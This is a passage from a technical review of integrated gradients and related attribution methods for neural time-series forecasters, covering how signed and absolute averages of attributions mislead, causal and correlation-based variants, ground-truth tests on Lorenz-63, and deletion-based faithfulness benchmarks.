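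Caraker and colleagues average absolute attributions over at least 25 models and call a pair of features tied when the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. They report that this brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Because integrated gradients is linear, the average of signed attributions explains the networks' average forecast. An operator who runs only one of the networks never issues that average forecast. Comparing the networks is still useful in that case, because in the experiments of Krell and colleagues, attributions that agreed across retrained networks were also closer to the known contributions.

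### Letting earlier values drive later ones

Ordinary integrated gradients moves every lag as though it were independent of the others. In reality, high demand at 16:00 is partly the reason for high demand at 17:00. Causal integrated gradients, which Michiels and colleagues published in October 2026, takes such links into account:

1. The user supplies a graph that shows which inputs cause which others.
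2. A separate model learns to predict each input from its causes.
3. The movement of each input along the path is split into a part that its causes predict and a remainder.
4. Each input gets credit for the effect of its own remainder, and for the movement it produces in the inputs it causes.

Michiels and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and gene expression, not on time series. For lags, time at least settles the direction of the arrows. Suppose each reading equals the previous one plus a surprise. For the input (1.00, 0.99), the surprise at lag 1 is 0.01, and the three forecasters give these results:

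| Weights | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Lag 2 now has the same attribution in all three networks, and the sums are still complete. But the averaged attributions violate the dummy axiom, because the (1, 0) network never reads lag 2, yet lag 2 gets nearly all the credit. An operator who used them to find the effect of a faulty reading at lag 2 would be badly misled. Michiels and colleagues describe the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and do not recommend it for debugging.

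With longer windows, the result depends on how many links the method follows. If each hour depends only on the hour before, and the network reads only lag 1, following one link moves most of the credit to lag 2. Following two, the most the current implementation allows, moves it to lag 3. Following all of them would move it to the oldest lag, which depends on the window length the operator chose. Hidden common causes are also a problem. If weather drives demand in successive hours but is missing from the inputs, the method will credit its effect to the lags.

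On the synthetic data, where the true causal effects were known, the method ranked the inputs at the top of the graph almost perfectly, while ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the results worse, but adding false arrows had little effect.

### Do recurrent networks really favour recent lags?

Attributions for recurrent networks often concentrate on the last few steps. Either the network has not retained information from the earlier steps, or the gradient does not reflect their effect.

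Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue for the second explanation. They trained LSTMs to sort synthetic series of 100 steps into two classes, placing the informative values early, in the middle or late. They then scored the overlap between gradient size and the informative values.

| Informative steps | Accuracy | Overlap |
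|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Middle 40 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Last 30 | 100% | 0.019 |

The first row isn't evidence of a fault in the gradients. Guessing would be right half the time, so the network had learned almost nothing from the early steps, and an explanation that assigns them no importance is correct. The second row is more troubling because the network must have used the middle steps. However, the overlap score also falls when all the gradients are small, as they tend to be when a classifier is very confident. The score is tiny even in the last row, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the gradients pointed to the wrong steps.

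Plain gradients can make recent lags look more important than they are, because an old lag whose effect has saturated gets a slope near zero. Integrated gradients addresses saturation but may not solve every such problem. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested integrated gradients and other methods on classifiers with over 95% accuracy. For every method, removing the highest-scoring inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy in much the same way as removing inputs at random.

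*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found a similar warning sign in Mamba, a language model that carries a state from word to word, as a recurrent network does. Integrated gradients gave high scores mainly to the latest words, but averaging the attributions over several noisy copies of the input revealed a second peak at the beginning of the text.

There are also good reasons to expect real forgetting. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that long memories are hard to train even when gradients do not vanish, especially if successive inputs are correlated. A unit that multiplies its state by λ at each step and adds the new reading settles at 1/(1 − λ) if the reading is always 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.501 moves the settled state from 2 to 2.004, while raising λ from 0.99 to 0.991 moves it from 100 to about 111. Small updates during training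 therefore have large effects on a unit with a long memory, and a slowly changing demand series is close to this constant case.

Zhao and colleagues compared LSTM, Transformer and DLinear forecasters on three datasets, using scores that do not rely on gradients. They found no consistent order in how strongly the three models favoured recent lags. Their windows had only 24 steps, and an LSTM can often retain information over that span.

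The operator can also test a particular forecaster without gradients by replacing lags 13 to 24 with their baseline values, keeping lags 1 to 12, and running the network again. If the forecast changes by 5 megawatts, the older half of the window matters little on that day, relative to that baseline. If it changes by 200 megawatts but the attributions to lags 13 to 24 were all close to zero, the recency in the attributions needs another explanation, such as an interaction with recent lags or an error in the code.

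### What to plot instead

A heat map with one row per feature and one column per lag shows all 48 attributions at once. Its colour scale should be centred on zero so that 4.0 and −2.7 have opposite colours. For a single feature, a running total from the oldest lag to the newest shows both any cancellation between lags and the final sum. For the (4, −3) network with the input (1.0, 0.9), it goes from 0 to −2.7 and then up to 1.3.

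Attributions are easier to interpret alongside the input window. In *AICHRONOLENS*, Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) explained an LSTM that forecasts mobile traffic from the last 20 readings, and grouped explanations with similar profiles. Each group contained very different traffic patterns. They suspect a fault in the explanation methods or the model, but correct explanations can also have similar profiles for different traffic patterns. For example, the (4, −3) network produces a large positive attribution followed by a large negative one whether demand is rising or falling.

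A map of lags against horizons can show when the lags that matter change with the horizon. *NVExplain* (2026) draws such maps for weather data, and prefers its own smooth map to a fragmented one from a Shapley method because the smooth one is easier to read. However, smoothness is a poor test of correctness, because the true map can be jagged, as it is for a network with weights of 4 and −3.

When reporting only one number for timing, Zhao and colleagues use the average lag, weighted by absolute attribution. This works when the attributions have one peak. But a demand forecaster that relies equally on the last hour and the same hour yesterday (lags 1 and 24) would get an average lag of 12.5 hours, even though it may not use any inputs near that lag.

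## What is lost when attributions are averaged over test samples?

A grid operator who explains the 18:00 forecast every day for a year has 365 tables of 48 attributions. No single table shows which inputs the network relies on in general. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that even an input with a large weight in a linear model gets almost no attribution when its value is close to the baseline.

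Attributions are usually averaged over the test set. *HMM-LSTM Fusion Model for Economic Forecasting* averages integrated gradients over the test set and the lags together. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) defines a feature's importance for a whole data set as the average of its absolute integrated gradients. The result depends heavily on whether the signs are kept, and both signed and absolute averages can mislead.

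### Why the signed mean vanishes

In a linear forecaster, a cell with weight w gets the attribution w · (x − x′) in each window. Averaging over the test windows gives

signed mean = w × (x̄ − x′)

where x̄ is the cell's mean over those windows. Suppose the baseline is the training mean and the test period has the same mean. The bracket is then zero, and so is the signed mean, whether the weight is 10 or 0.1. Days above the average cancel days below it.

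If the series has drifted, the signed mean is the weight times the drift. Suppose demand has risen by 0.2 standard deviations since training. A lag of demand with a weight of 10 then has a signed mean of 2, and one with a weight of 0.1 has a signed mean of 0.02. These lags are ranked correctly because they all drifted by the same amount. But a temperature input with a weight of −10 and no drift still has a signed mean of zero.

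The choice of test dates matters for the same reason. Suppose the forecast falls by 0.2 gigawatts for each standard deviation of temperature. With the same network and baseline, the signed mean attribution for temperature is +0.2 gigawatts over a winter one standard deviation below the yearly mean and −0.2 gigawatts over a summer one standard deviation above it.

Drawing the baselines from the test windows makes the cancellation exact for any network, linear or not. Swapping the input and baseline reverses the path between them, which leaves the average slopes unchanged but flips the sign of every difference x − x′. The two sets of attributions from each pair of windows therefore cancel, and every signed mean is zero.

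When a nonlinear forecaster uses the mean window as its baseline, the signed attributions usually don't cancel completely when averaged over the test samples. By completeness, their means add up to the average forecast minus the forecast for the mean window. For example, take the two-lag forecaster f = 10 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂ and a test set consisting of the windows (0, 0) and (4, 4), which makes the baseline (2, 2).

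| Window | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Signed mean | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute mean | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The 4 is the difference between the average forecast, 22, and the forecast for the mean window, 18. The term 2x₁ adds −4 to lag 1's attribution in the first window and +4 in the second, so it cancels in the signed mean. Only the product x₁x₂ still contributes, which makes the two lags look equally important.

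The signed mean is useful for comparing two periods. If the operator wants to know why this winter's forecasts were higher than last winter's, last winter's windows can serve as the baselines. The signed means over this winter then add up to the difference between the two average forecasts. Here the operator wants to explain the drift that was a problem above.

### What the absolute mean measures

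Averaging absolute attributions prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but the result mixes how strongly the network responds to an input with how much that input varies. For a linear forecaster, the mean absolute attribution is |w| times the input's average distance from its baseline, where w is the input's weight. If the input is normally distributed around the baseline, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations. An input with a weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 then gets the same score, 0.08, as one with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.

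Standardising the inputs removes much of this problem, but not for rare events. If a public holiday lowers the forecast by 1.5 gigawatts on 10 days of the year, its mean absolute attribution over the year is 41 megawatts, so it ranks below a lag that moves the forecast by 50 megawatts every day.

*Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) uses expected gradients to explain predicted flood depths for 885 test samples, holding the terrain inputs fixed. It reports absolute means in metres, which makes them easy to read. The three highest-ranked of its 348 weather inputs, all measures of recent water supply, each changed the predicted depth by about 3 centimetres on average. Together they made up 25% of the sum of absolute means over all the weather inputs, so that sum must be roughly 36 centimetres. Positive and negative attributions within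 a sample partly cancel in the prediction, so the sum does not describe any difference between predictions.

The absolute mean also drops the sign, so weights of 2 and −2 give the same score. This can make two methods appear to agree more closely, as it did for sensitivities and Input×Gradient on the Lorenz-63 network.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* uses both the absolute mean and a second score, which averages the attributions before dropping the sign. The second score is meant to give less weight to features whose attributions have mixed signs, on the view that their role is uncertain. That may suit a classifier, but in a demand forecaster an input's attributions have mixed signs whenever its value is sometimes above its baseline and sometimes below it. The second score would therefore discard even the most dependable inputs.

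Numerical error also inflates the absolute mean. Suppose a lag has no effect, but its computed attributions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, for example because expected gradients used too few draws. Over 365 windows, the errors mostly cancel in the signed mean, leaving an error of about 0.3 megawatts. The absolute mean stays at about 4 megawatts however many windows are averaged. The same happens when a lag does have an effect. If the true attributions have a standard deviation of 3 megawatts and the errors have one of 4, the absolute mean is 4 megawatts instead of 2.4. If the absolute mean falls when the operator doubles the number of draws, part of the original value came from numerical error.

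An operator with several trained networks has to keep the signs of the attributions until after averaging over the networks. Only signed attributions average to those of the mean forecast, because integrated gradients is linear in the model, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) also notes. If two networks attribute 30 and −10 megawatts to a lag, the mean forecast attributes 10 to it. Averaging the absolute values gives 20, which is not the attribution for either network or for the mean forecast.

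Averaging the slopes without multiplying them by x − x′ separates the network's response from the spread of the data. For a linear forecaster, this average equals the weight w, including its sign, on any test set. A table can list the input's standard deviation in the next column.

### Opposite effects in different seasons

Average slopes can also cancel if an input has opposite effects under different conditions. Suppose the baseline is the seasonal mean and the calendar inputs stay fixed. One network has learned that warmth lowers demand in January, when people use heating, and raises it in July, when they use cooling. Another has wrongly learned that warmth always raises demand. The table gives the attributions to temperature in gigawatts.

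| Day | Temperature relative to the season | Seasonal network | Uniform network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm day in January | +4 °C | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Cold day in January | −4 °C | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Warm day in July | +4 °C | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Cold day in July | −4 °C | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute mean | | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither average distinguishes the two networks, although one of them is wrong for half the year. Splitting the signed mean by season does not help, because the attributions for warm and cold days cancel within January. Splitting the average slope by season does distinguish them. The seasonal network's average slope is −0.1 gigawatts per degree in January and +0.1 in July, while the uniform network's is +0.1 in both months. A scatter plot of attribution against temperature, coloured by season, also shows the difference without any averaging, because the seasonal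 network's points fall on two crossing lines.

*RHALE* (2023) deals with the same problem in accumulated local effects, a method that averages how a model's output changes as one feature changes. In its example, a feature appears to have no effect because opposite effects in two groups of cases cancel. It therefore reports the standard deviation of the individual effects next to their average. For the seasonal network, the slopes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a network that ignored temperature would have 0 for both. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a similar measure, and takes the square root of the variance so that the spread is in the units of the output, which an operator could read in megawatts.

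Some forecasting studies split their explanations into groups before averaging them. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (2019) averaged absolute gradients separately over the lowest and highest 5% of river flows, using models trained on 531 catchments in the United States. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's current GDP growth, computes integrated gradients for individual observations, follows each predictor over time and compares different economic conditions. It also reports an overall mean, but readers can see the attributions behind it.

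### Triggers at different lags

Averaging attributions can produce a profile that occurs in none of the test windows. Suppose a cold front raises the demand forecast by 600 megawatts, and that it arrived two hours before the forecast in half the windows and eight hours before in the other half. Each explanation has a single peak of 600 megawatts, at lag 2 or lag 8, but the average has a peak of 300 megawatts at both lags. Averaging the absolute values gives the same result, because there are no opposite signs to cancel.

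If the front is equally likely to arrive at any of the last 12 lags, the average attribution is 50 megawatts at each lag. A network that responds to the average temperature of the last 12 hours could produce the same plot, although it has learned something different.

*Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) argues that averaged attribution maps are of limited use for images because the features are in different places in different images. Time series have the same problem, though it is less obvious. When an operator issues forecasts every hour, lag 2 is sometimes 4:00 and sometimes 16:00, so anything tied to the time of day appears at different lags. Averaging only over forecasts issued at the same hour avoids this.

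For events without a fixed hour, the windows can be aligned on the event. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* centres each six-day window on the catalogued time at which fast solar wind meets slow wind. Averaged over 102 test events, the attributions concentrate around the centre, where the physical changes occur. However, alignment does not solve the problem of signs. Proton density has the largest absolute mean, with 24.3% of the total, yet its signed mean is negative at several time steps near the centre. The paper's explanation is that density jumps up and down inside these regions, and that a dip counts as evidence against an event. This is plausible, and a plot of attribution against density would test it. The ranking also varied between events. In a weak one, magnetic field strength ranked first instead of density.

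The alignment should use something in the data, such as the hour when the temperature dropped. Shifting each profile so that its largest attribution falls in the same place would produce a peak in the average even if the attributions were pure noise.

### How far attribution peaks can move

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* measured this kind of displacement in space. The study used a network that forecasts French weather on a 2.5-kilometre grid, and the output to be explained was rainfall around Paris. It added random noise to one input, the west–east wind at high altitude, and recomputed the gradient map for 100 episodes of heavy rain.

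At moderate noise levels, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of the gradient map moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. The peak moved by up to about 32 kilometres for a one-hour forecast and up to 115 kilometres for a five-hour forecast, which the network makes one hour at a time by feeding its own output back in. These are plain gradients for noisy copies of a single weather situation, not integrated gradients for different test samples, but averaging blurs displaced peaks in either case.

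The proposed remedy, WassersteinGrad, replaces the average with a barycentre. If each map is a pile of sand, the barycentre is the pile that takes the least total work to turn into all the others, where work grows with the square of the distance moved. Displaced copies of one peak then give one peak in the middle, whereas averaging blurs them together. On a test that removes the highest-scoring grid points, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 for the five-hour forecasts, compared with 0.757 for ordinary averaging of the noisy gradients. The standard errors are about 0.016, so the test does not show that either method is better. But the barycentre was far more stable when the input changed slightly.

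The barycentre can only be computed from non-negative values, so the method first takes the absolute values of each attribution map and scales them to sum to 1. This removes the signs and the magnitudes in megawatts. A second version multiplies the barycentre by the original gradient to restore the signs.

For the cold front, a barycentre would be worse than the average. Half the peaks are at lag 2 and half at lag 8, so the barycentre would have a single full-height peak at lag 5, where no window has one. The method suits one event with uncertain timing. When the windows form two distinct groups, the operator needs to separate them before computing a barycentre.

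### Three kinds of flood

Hydrologists have shown how to find such groups when nobody knows them in advance. Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, explained the largest flood of each year in 977 European catchments, 53,968 floods in all. They trained ten LSTMs per catchment to estimate a day's river flow from 180 days of rainfall, temperature and day length. They then did the following:

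1. Compute integrated gradients for each flood with all ten networks, and average them with their signs.
2. Add up each feature's attributions over the last 7 days and over the 173 days before that, which leaves six numbers per flood.
3. Divide the six numbers by the sum of their absolute values, so that large and small floods are comparable.
4. Group floods with similar numbers, using k-means clustering.

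The floods fell into three groups. Recent rain dominated in 49.9% of them, and earlier rain, which leaves the soil wet, dominated in 34.6%. In the remaining 15.5%, recent warmth raised the estimated flow. These floods occurred mainly in northern Europe and the mountains, where warmth melts snow. In the two rain groups, earlier warmth generally lowered the estimated flow, probably because it dried the soil. Averaging over all floods would have combined these opposite effects of temperature into one figure.

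Averaging within each catchment would still have combined different flood types in 52.1% of the catchments. A catchment with two flood types counted as mixed unless one type caused more than 85% of its floods. Classifying individual floods also showed that the share caused by snowmelt fell by 0.8 percentage points per decade between 1950 and 2020. Jiang and colleagues argue that averages tend to obscure such changes.

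The groups are reasonably robust, as replacing the 7-day window with a 5-day one changed their shares by at most 1.2 percentage points. But k-means assigns every flood to one group, even those with several causes. *Compounding effects in flood drivers challenge estimates of extreme river floods* (Jiang, Tarasova and colleagues, 2024) found that combinations of causes are common worldwide and often matter more in larger floods.

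How attributions are summarized before clustering also matters. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, grouped SHAP attributions from an LSTM covering 5,203 river basins into six flood types. For each input that changes over time, they used seven time windows, the shortest covering the most recent three days and the longest covering days 181 to 364 before the target date. They computed four numbers per window: the signed sum, the absolute sum, the average timing, and how concentrated the attributions were on a few days. They then trained a simpler model to reproduce the LSTM's output from the flood types and basin properties. The simpler model reproduced the output well in 50.3% of the basins, but in only 10.9% when the attributions were summarized as plain sums over three broad windows. Because the number of windows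 also changed, the drop cannot be attributed to the missing timing and concentration alone.

A grid operator could cluster a year of demand explanations in the same way and report each group's size and average. Within a group, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles show whether the average describes a typical day.

### Overlapping windows and uncertainty

The standard error of an attribution averaged over 8,760 hourly windows is easy to underestimate, because the windows are not independent. Two successive windows share 23 of their 24 hours, and cold spells last for days. If the attributions to a lag have a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, the usual formula for independent samples gives a standard error of 300/√8760, or about 3 megawatts. If the year contains only about 52 independent weeks, the standard error is closer to 300/√52, or 42 megawatts.

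Resampling in blocks accounts for this. The operator cuts the year into weeks, draws 52 of them at random with replacement, computes the average, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the thousand averages estimates the uncertainty. The blocks should be longer than both the input window and a typical spell of weather, but short enough to leave a few dozen of them. Resampling a single year cannot show how much one winter differs from another.

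### Integrated Gradient Correlation

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, propose a summary that keeps the signs and still adds up to something. It weights each attribution by how far the observed outcome was from its mean:

Cᵢⱼ = average of [Aᵢⱼ × (y − ȳ)] / (σ_F × σ_y)

Here y is the observed demand for each test window, ȳ is its mean, and σ_F and σ_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations. The sum of Cᵢⱼ over all cells is the correlation between forecasts and observations. This is because the attributions in each window sum to F(X) minus the baseline forecast. The baseline forecast is constant, so its product with y − ȳ averages to zero. That leaves the covariance of forecasts and observations, divided by their standard deviations.

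For a linear forecaster, the baseline cancels in the same way, and Cᵢⱼ is the input's weight w times the covariance of the input with y, divided by σ_F × σ_y. Using the mean as the baseline therefore does not make Cᵢⱼ zero. Suppose a forecast is 0.9 times demand minus 0.2 times temperature, both standardised and uncorrelated, and the observations equal the forecast plus noise with a variance of 0.15. Cᵢⱼ is then 0.88 for demand and 0.04 for temperature, which add up to the correlation of 0.92 between the forecast and the observations.

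Temperature's value is positive although its weight is negative, because a positive value means that the input's attributions rise and fall with observed demand. The direction of the effect is therefore lost here too. An input with a negative value can still improve the forecast. For example, if a network has weights of 4 and −3 on two lags whose correlation is 0.95, and its forecasts are perfect, the values are 2.09 and −1.09. Here the second lag corrects a response to the first that would otherwise be too strong. Lelièvre and Chen interpret negative values similarly in their own results, where a network estimates the contrast of a picture from the brain activity of someone looking at it.

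If observed demand moves with the forecast, the seasonal network's positive and negative attributions to temperature no longer cancel. But the uniform network could get a similar score if tested where warmth raises demand all year, so a split by season is still necessary. The method also doesn't handle triggers whose position varies between samples. Lelièvre and Chen recommend it only when information stays in the same position across the data set, and give the counterexample of a cat, which may appear anywhere in a photograph.

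If the baseline changes from window to window, as last week's demand does, the baseline forecast is no longer constant and the values no longer sum to the correlation. Correlation also ignores bias, so forecasting 1 gigawatt too high every time does not lower the score. Lelièvre and Chen tested the method on brain scans and handwritten digits, not on forecasts. To describe the forecasts rather than their accuracy, an operator can replace y with F(X) throughout. The values then add up to 1 and divide the variance of the forecasts among the inputs. In the linear example, demand accounts for 95% and temperature for 5%.

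## Do the attributions describe what the forecaster has learned?

An attribution can be right in three senses. It is numerically accurate if it is close to the exact integral, which the completeness check and extra integration steps help to establish. It is faithful if it matches how the network responds to its inputs. It is true of the process if it also matches how demand itself responds to temperature and past demand.

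An attribution can meet the first two standards and fail the third. In the earlier seasonal example, the uniform network's temperature attribution on a warm January day was +0.4 gigawatts. That figure can be exact and faithful even though the warmth lowered demand.

### A system with known equations

Testing the third standard requires knowing the process, and nobody knows the equations of electricity demand. Higgs and colleagues therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, whose state consists of three numbers:

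dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. Within a lobe, states that start close together stay close for a while. In the region between the lobes, a tiny difference can determine which lobe the state enters next.

The network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLUs. It reads the current state and forecasts the state 0.25 time units later, which takes the usual numerical method 25 steps. On held-out data it reached an R² of 0.9999, leaving 0.01% of the variance unexplained.

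Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could compute the true slope of each output with respect to each input without using the network. From these slopes they built three references, one for each family of explanation methods:

- For sensitivities, the reference is the true slope itself.
- For Input×Gradient and its relatives, it is the true slope times the input.
- For integrated gradients and Shapley values, it is the true slope averaged along the path from the mean state, times the input's distance from that state.

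They compared seven methods with all three references at 500 points. Methods had the same sign as their own family's reference in 90 to 100% of cases, compared with 65 to 76% for another family's. The sizes of the scores separated the families more sharply. Their correlation with the matched reference was 0.86 to 0.99, and with a mismatched one only 0.19 to 0.33. (These figures leave out one method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions.)

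Integrated gradients and the true sensitivities measure different things, so someone who judged one by the other would have wrongly concluded that the method or the network was badly flawed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every attribution method makes assumptions, and asks researchers to report them with every heat map or ranking.

The high matched scores suggest that the network has learned the right slopes, but they are weak evidence that integrated gradients divides credit sensibly. Each reference applies a method's own formula to the true equations, so even a poor formula would score well on such a network.

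### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

The explanations often agreed least with the references where the forecasts were most accurate. Higgs and colleagues measured how much more strongly the system stretches small differences in one direction than in others. As the stretching became more uneven, the explanation error fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error rose, though the correlation was only 0.23.

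Their explanation is that mistakes grow slowly within a lobe, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well, whereas in the corridor a good forecast requires roughly the right slopes. Part of the trend may also come from the score, which measures the angle between two tables of slopes. When one direction dominates both tables, the angle is small even if the smaller entries disagree.

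Models that forecast demand can also make nearly the same forecasts but have different attributions, as the three linear forecasters did. An accurate forecast on a quiet night is weak evidence that the attributions describe demand correctly.

Lorenz-63 is an unusually favourable case because the network receives the complete state and there are no hidden causes. For real weather, the closest substitute for a known answer is the gradients of a conventional physical model. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons of this kind. Baño-Medina and colleagues found that the gradients of an AI model and a physical model linked the intensification of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow band of moist air. Tian and colleagues got a worse result for GraphCast, a graph-based weather model. Its gradients were numerically exact, but they overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten and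 lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts. Neither comparison tested integrated gradients, but the method averages gradients, so it would probably inherit such errors.

### Deleting the important inputs

Without known equations, researchers usually test only faithfulness to the network. The most common method is a deletion test:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked inputs with some uninformative value.
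3. Run the network again and record how much the output changes.
4. Repeat with inputs in random order. A faithful ranking should change the output more.

The result of replacing an input depends on the replacement value, just as an attribution depends on the baseline. Suppose a forecaster adds two standardised inputs, x₁ + x₂, and the window is (2, 0.5). From a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 2 and 0.5. Replacing the inputs one at a time with zero changes the forecast by 2 and 0.5, which gives the same ranking. Replacing them with last week's values of 1.9 and −1 changes the forecast by 0.1 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking even though the attributions are exact.

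For any linear forecaster, replacing an input with its baseline value changes the forecast by exactly that input's attribution. A deletion test therefore favours explanations whose baseline matches the test's replacement value. Repeating the test with a second replacement value shows how much the result depends on the choice of that value.

Deletion also creates unusual input windows. If demand is 9 gigawatts for several hours and the test sets one of those hours to 7, the forecast may change because no such dip appeared in the training data. Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing physically coherent groups of variables together. For demand, this could mean replacing a whole evening's values with those from another real evening.

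The test should measure how much the forecast changes, not how much its error changes. If a network relies on a misleading input, deleting that input can make the forecast more accurate, and a test based on error would penalize an explanation that correctly marked the input as important. *TIMING* makes this argument for classifiers.

### When deleted inputs cancel

Deleting several inputs together causes another problem. Suppose f = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.8x₄, every input is 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. The forecast is 2.8, and lags 1 and 2 have the largest effects.

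| Deleted lags | Change when deleted together | Sum of the changes when deleted one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Deleting the pairs together makes lags 3 and 4 look more important, because the effects of lags 1 and 2 mostly cancel. *TIMING* proposes adding up the absolute changes instead. If X₀ is the original window and Xₖ is the window after deleting the k inputs with the largest absolute attributions, the cumulative prediction difference is

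CPD = |F(X₀) − F(X₁)| + |F(X₁) − F(X₂)| + … + |F(X_{K−1}) − F(X_K)|

For a classifier, each term adds up the changes in all the class probabilities. A higher score is better. For a companion score, the inputs with the smallest attributions are deleted first, and a lower score is better.

The main comparison uses a recurrent network that predicts whether hospital patients will die. The table gives the cumulative score for 50 deleted values and, for the older test, the share of predictions that stayed the same when 10% of the values were deleted together. A lower share counts as better.

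| Method | Cumulative difference | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value | 0.342 | 97.4% |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with signs | 0.248 | 85.5% |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.0% |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 98.1% |

Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask that marks which values matter, and Extrmask was the best method of this kind on the cumulative score. On the older test, Extrmask beats integrated gradients when the attributions from integrated gradients are ranked by absolute value. Integrated gradients comes first when the ranking keeps their signs, because the deleted values then all push the prediction in the same direction. The older test therefore partly measured whether signs agreed.

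TIMING, which keeps random segments of the window fixed along the path, has a less certain lead. The two top scores each have a standard error of 0.021. These tests replaced deleted values with zero, which is also the baseline for both methods. When the tests used an average instead, integrated gradients fell to 0.172 and TIMING to 0.177, with standard errors of 0.011. On data from a boiler, however, TIMING scored much higher than integrated gradients with either replacement (1.578 against 0.752 with zeros, and 1.259 against 0.759 with averages).

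*TIMING* acknowledges that an order deliberately alternating between positive and negative effects can inflate the cumulative score. The ranking must therefore use absolute values only.

The mask-based methods did better on synthetic data where the values that determined the class were known. On one data set, ContraLSP scored 0.851 for how many of these values it recovered, while integrated gradients scored 0.433. But integrated gradients had the higher cumulative difference, 0.196 against 0.158. *TIMING* argues that a classifier need not rely on the values that generated the label, so this comparison tests whether attributions match how the data were generated more than whether they are faithful to the classifier.

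That defence works less well for very accurate networks. For the accurate classifiers mentioned earlier, Ismail and colleagues expected a good method to highlight only the informative values. In one of their data sets, integrated gradients and the other methods found the right time steps but couldn't tell which features mattered within them. For a forecaster, the attributions would correctly pick out 18:00 yesterday but not show whether temperature or demand mattered at that hour.

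### Tests on forecasting networks

Researchers applied deletion tests to classification before they applied them to forecasting. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2020) adapted two of these tests for forecasts. The first measures the average change in the forecast as the ten highest-ranked inputs are deleted. The second measures what share of the inputs must be deleted before the forecast changes by 10%. The paper replaces deleted inputs with random draws from the feature's own distribution and averages over many draws.

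They did not test integrated gradients, but their results show how much the choice of test matters. One test measured the share of inputs that had to be deleted to move an LSTM's forecast of household electricity use by 10%. This share was 51 to 52% when inputs were deleted in random order and 13 to 14% when they were deleted in SHAP's order. It was only 11 to 13% for a simpler method, which scores each input by replacing it with its overall mean, but SHAP did better on the ten-input test.

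Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, did include integrated gradients, in a comparison of eleven methods on five modern forecasters. The forecasters predict 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic from the previous 96. One test deletes the highest-ranked 5 to 15% of inputs, and the forecast should change a lot. The other keeps only those inputs and masks the rest, and the forecast should change little. These are the electricity results for three of the forecasters:

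| Forecaster | Integrated gradients, top inputs deleted | Integrated gradients, only top inputs kept | WinTSR, top inputs deleted | WinTSR, only top inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 10.7 | 19.0 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| iTransformer | 16.1 | 24.8 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| CALF | 14.7 | 20.6 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

On iTransformer and CALF, integrated gradients was the best method on the first test and the worst on the second. Overall, it ranked sixth on electricity and fourth on traffic. Islam and Fox's own method, WinTSR, ranked first on both datasets. WinTSR scores inputs by masking them and measuring how much the forecast changes, so it is well suited to tests that also mask inputs.

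The signs of the attributions may explain the split result. In the four-lag example, lags 1 and 3 have the largest signed attributions. Deleting both changes the forecast by 5, while keeping only those two gives a forecast of 5, which is 2.2 away from the original. Ranking by absolute value selects lags 1 and 2 instead. Deleting these changes the forecast by 1, and keeping only these changes it by 1.8. The signed ranking therefore does better on the deletion test, where a larger change is better, and worse on the keeping test, where a smaller change is better.

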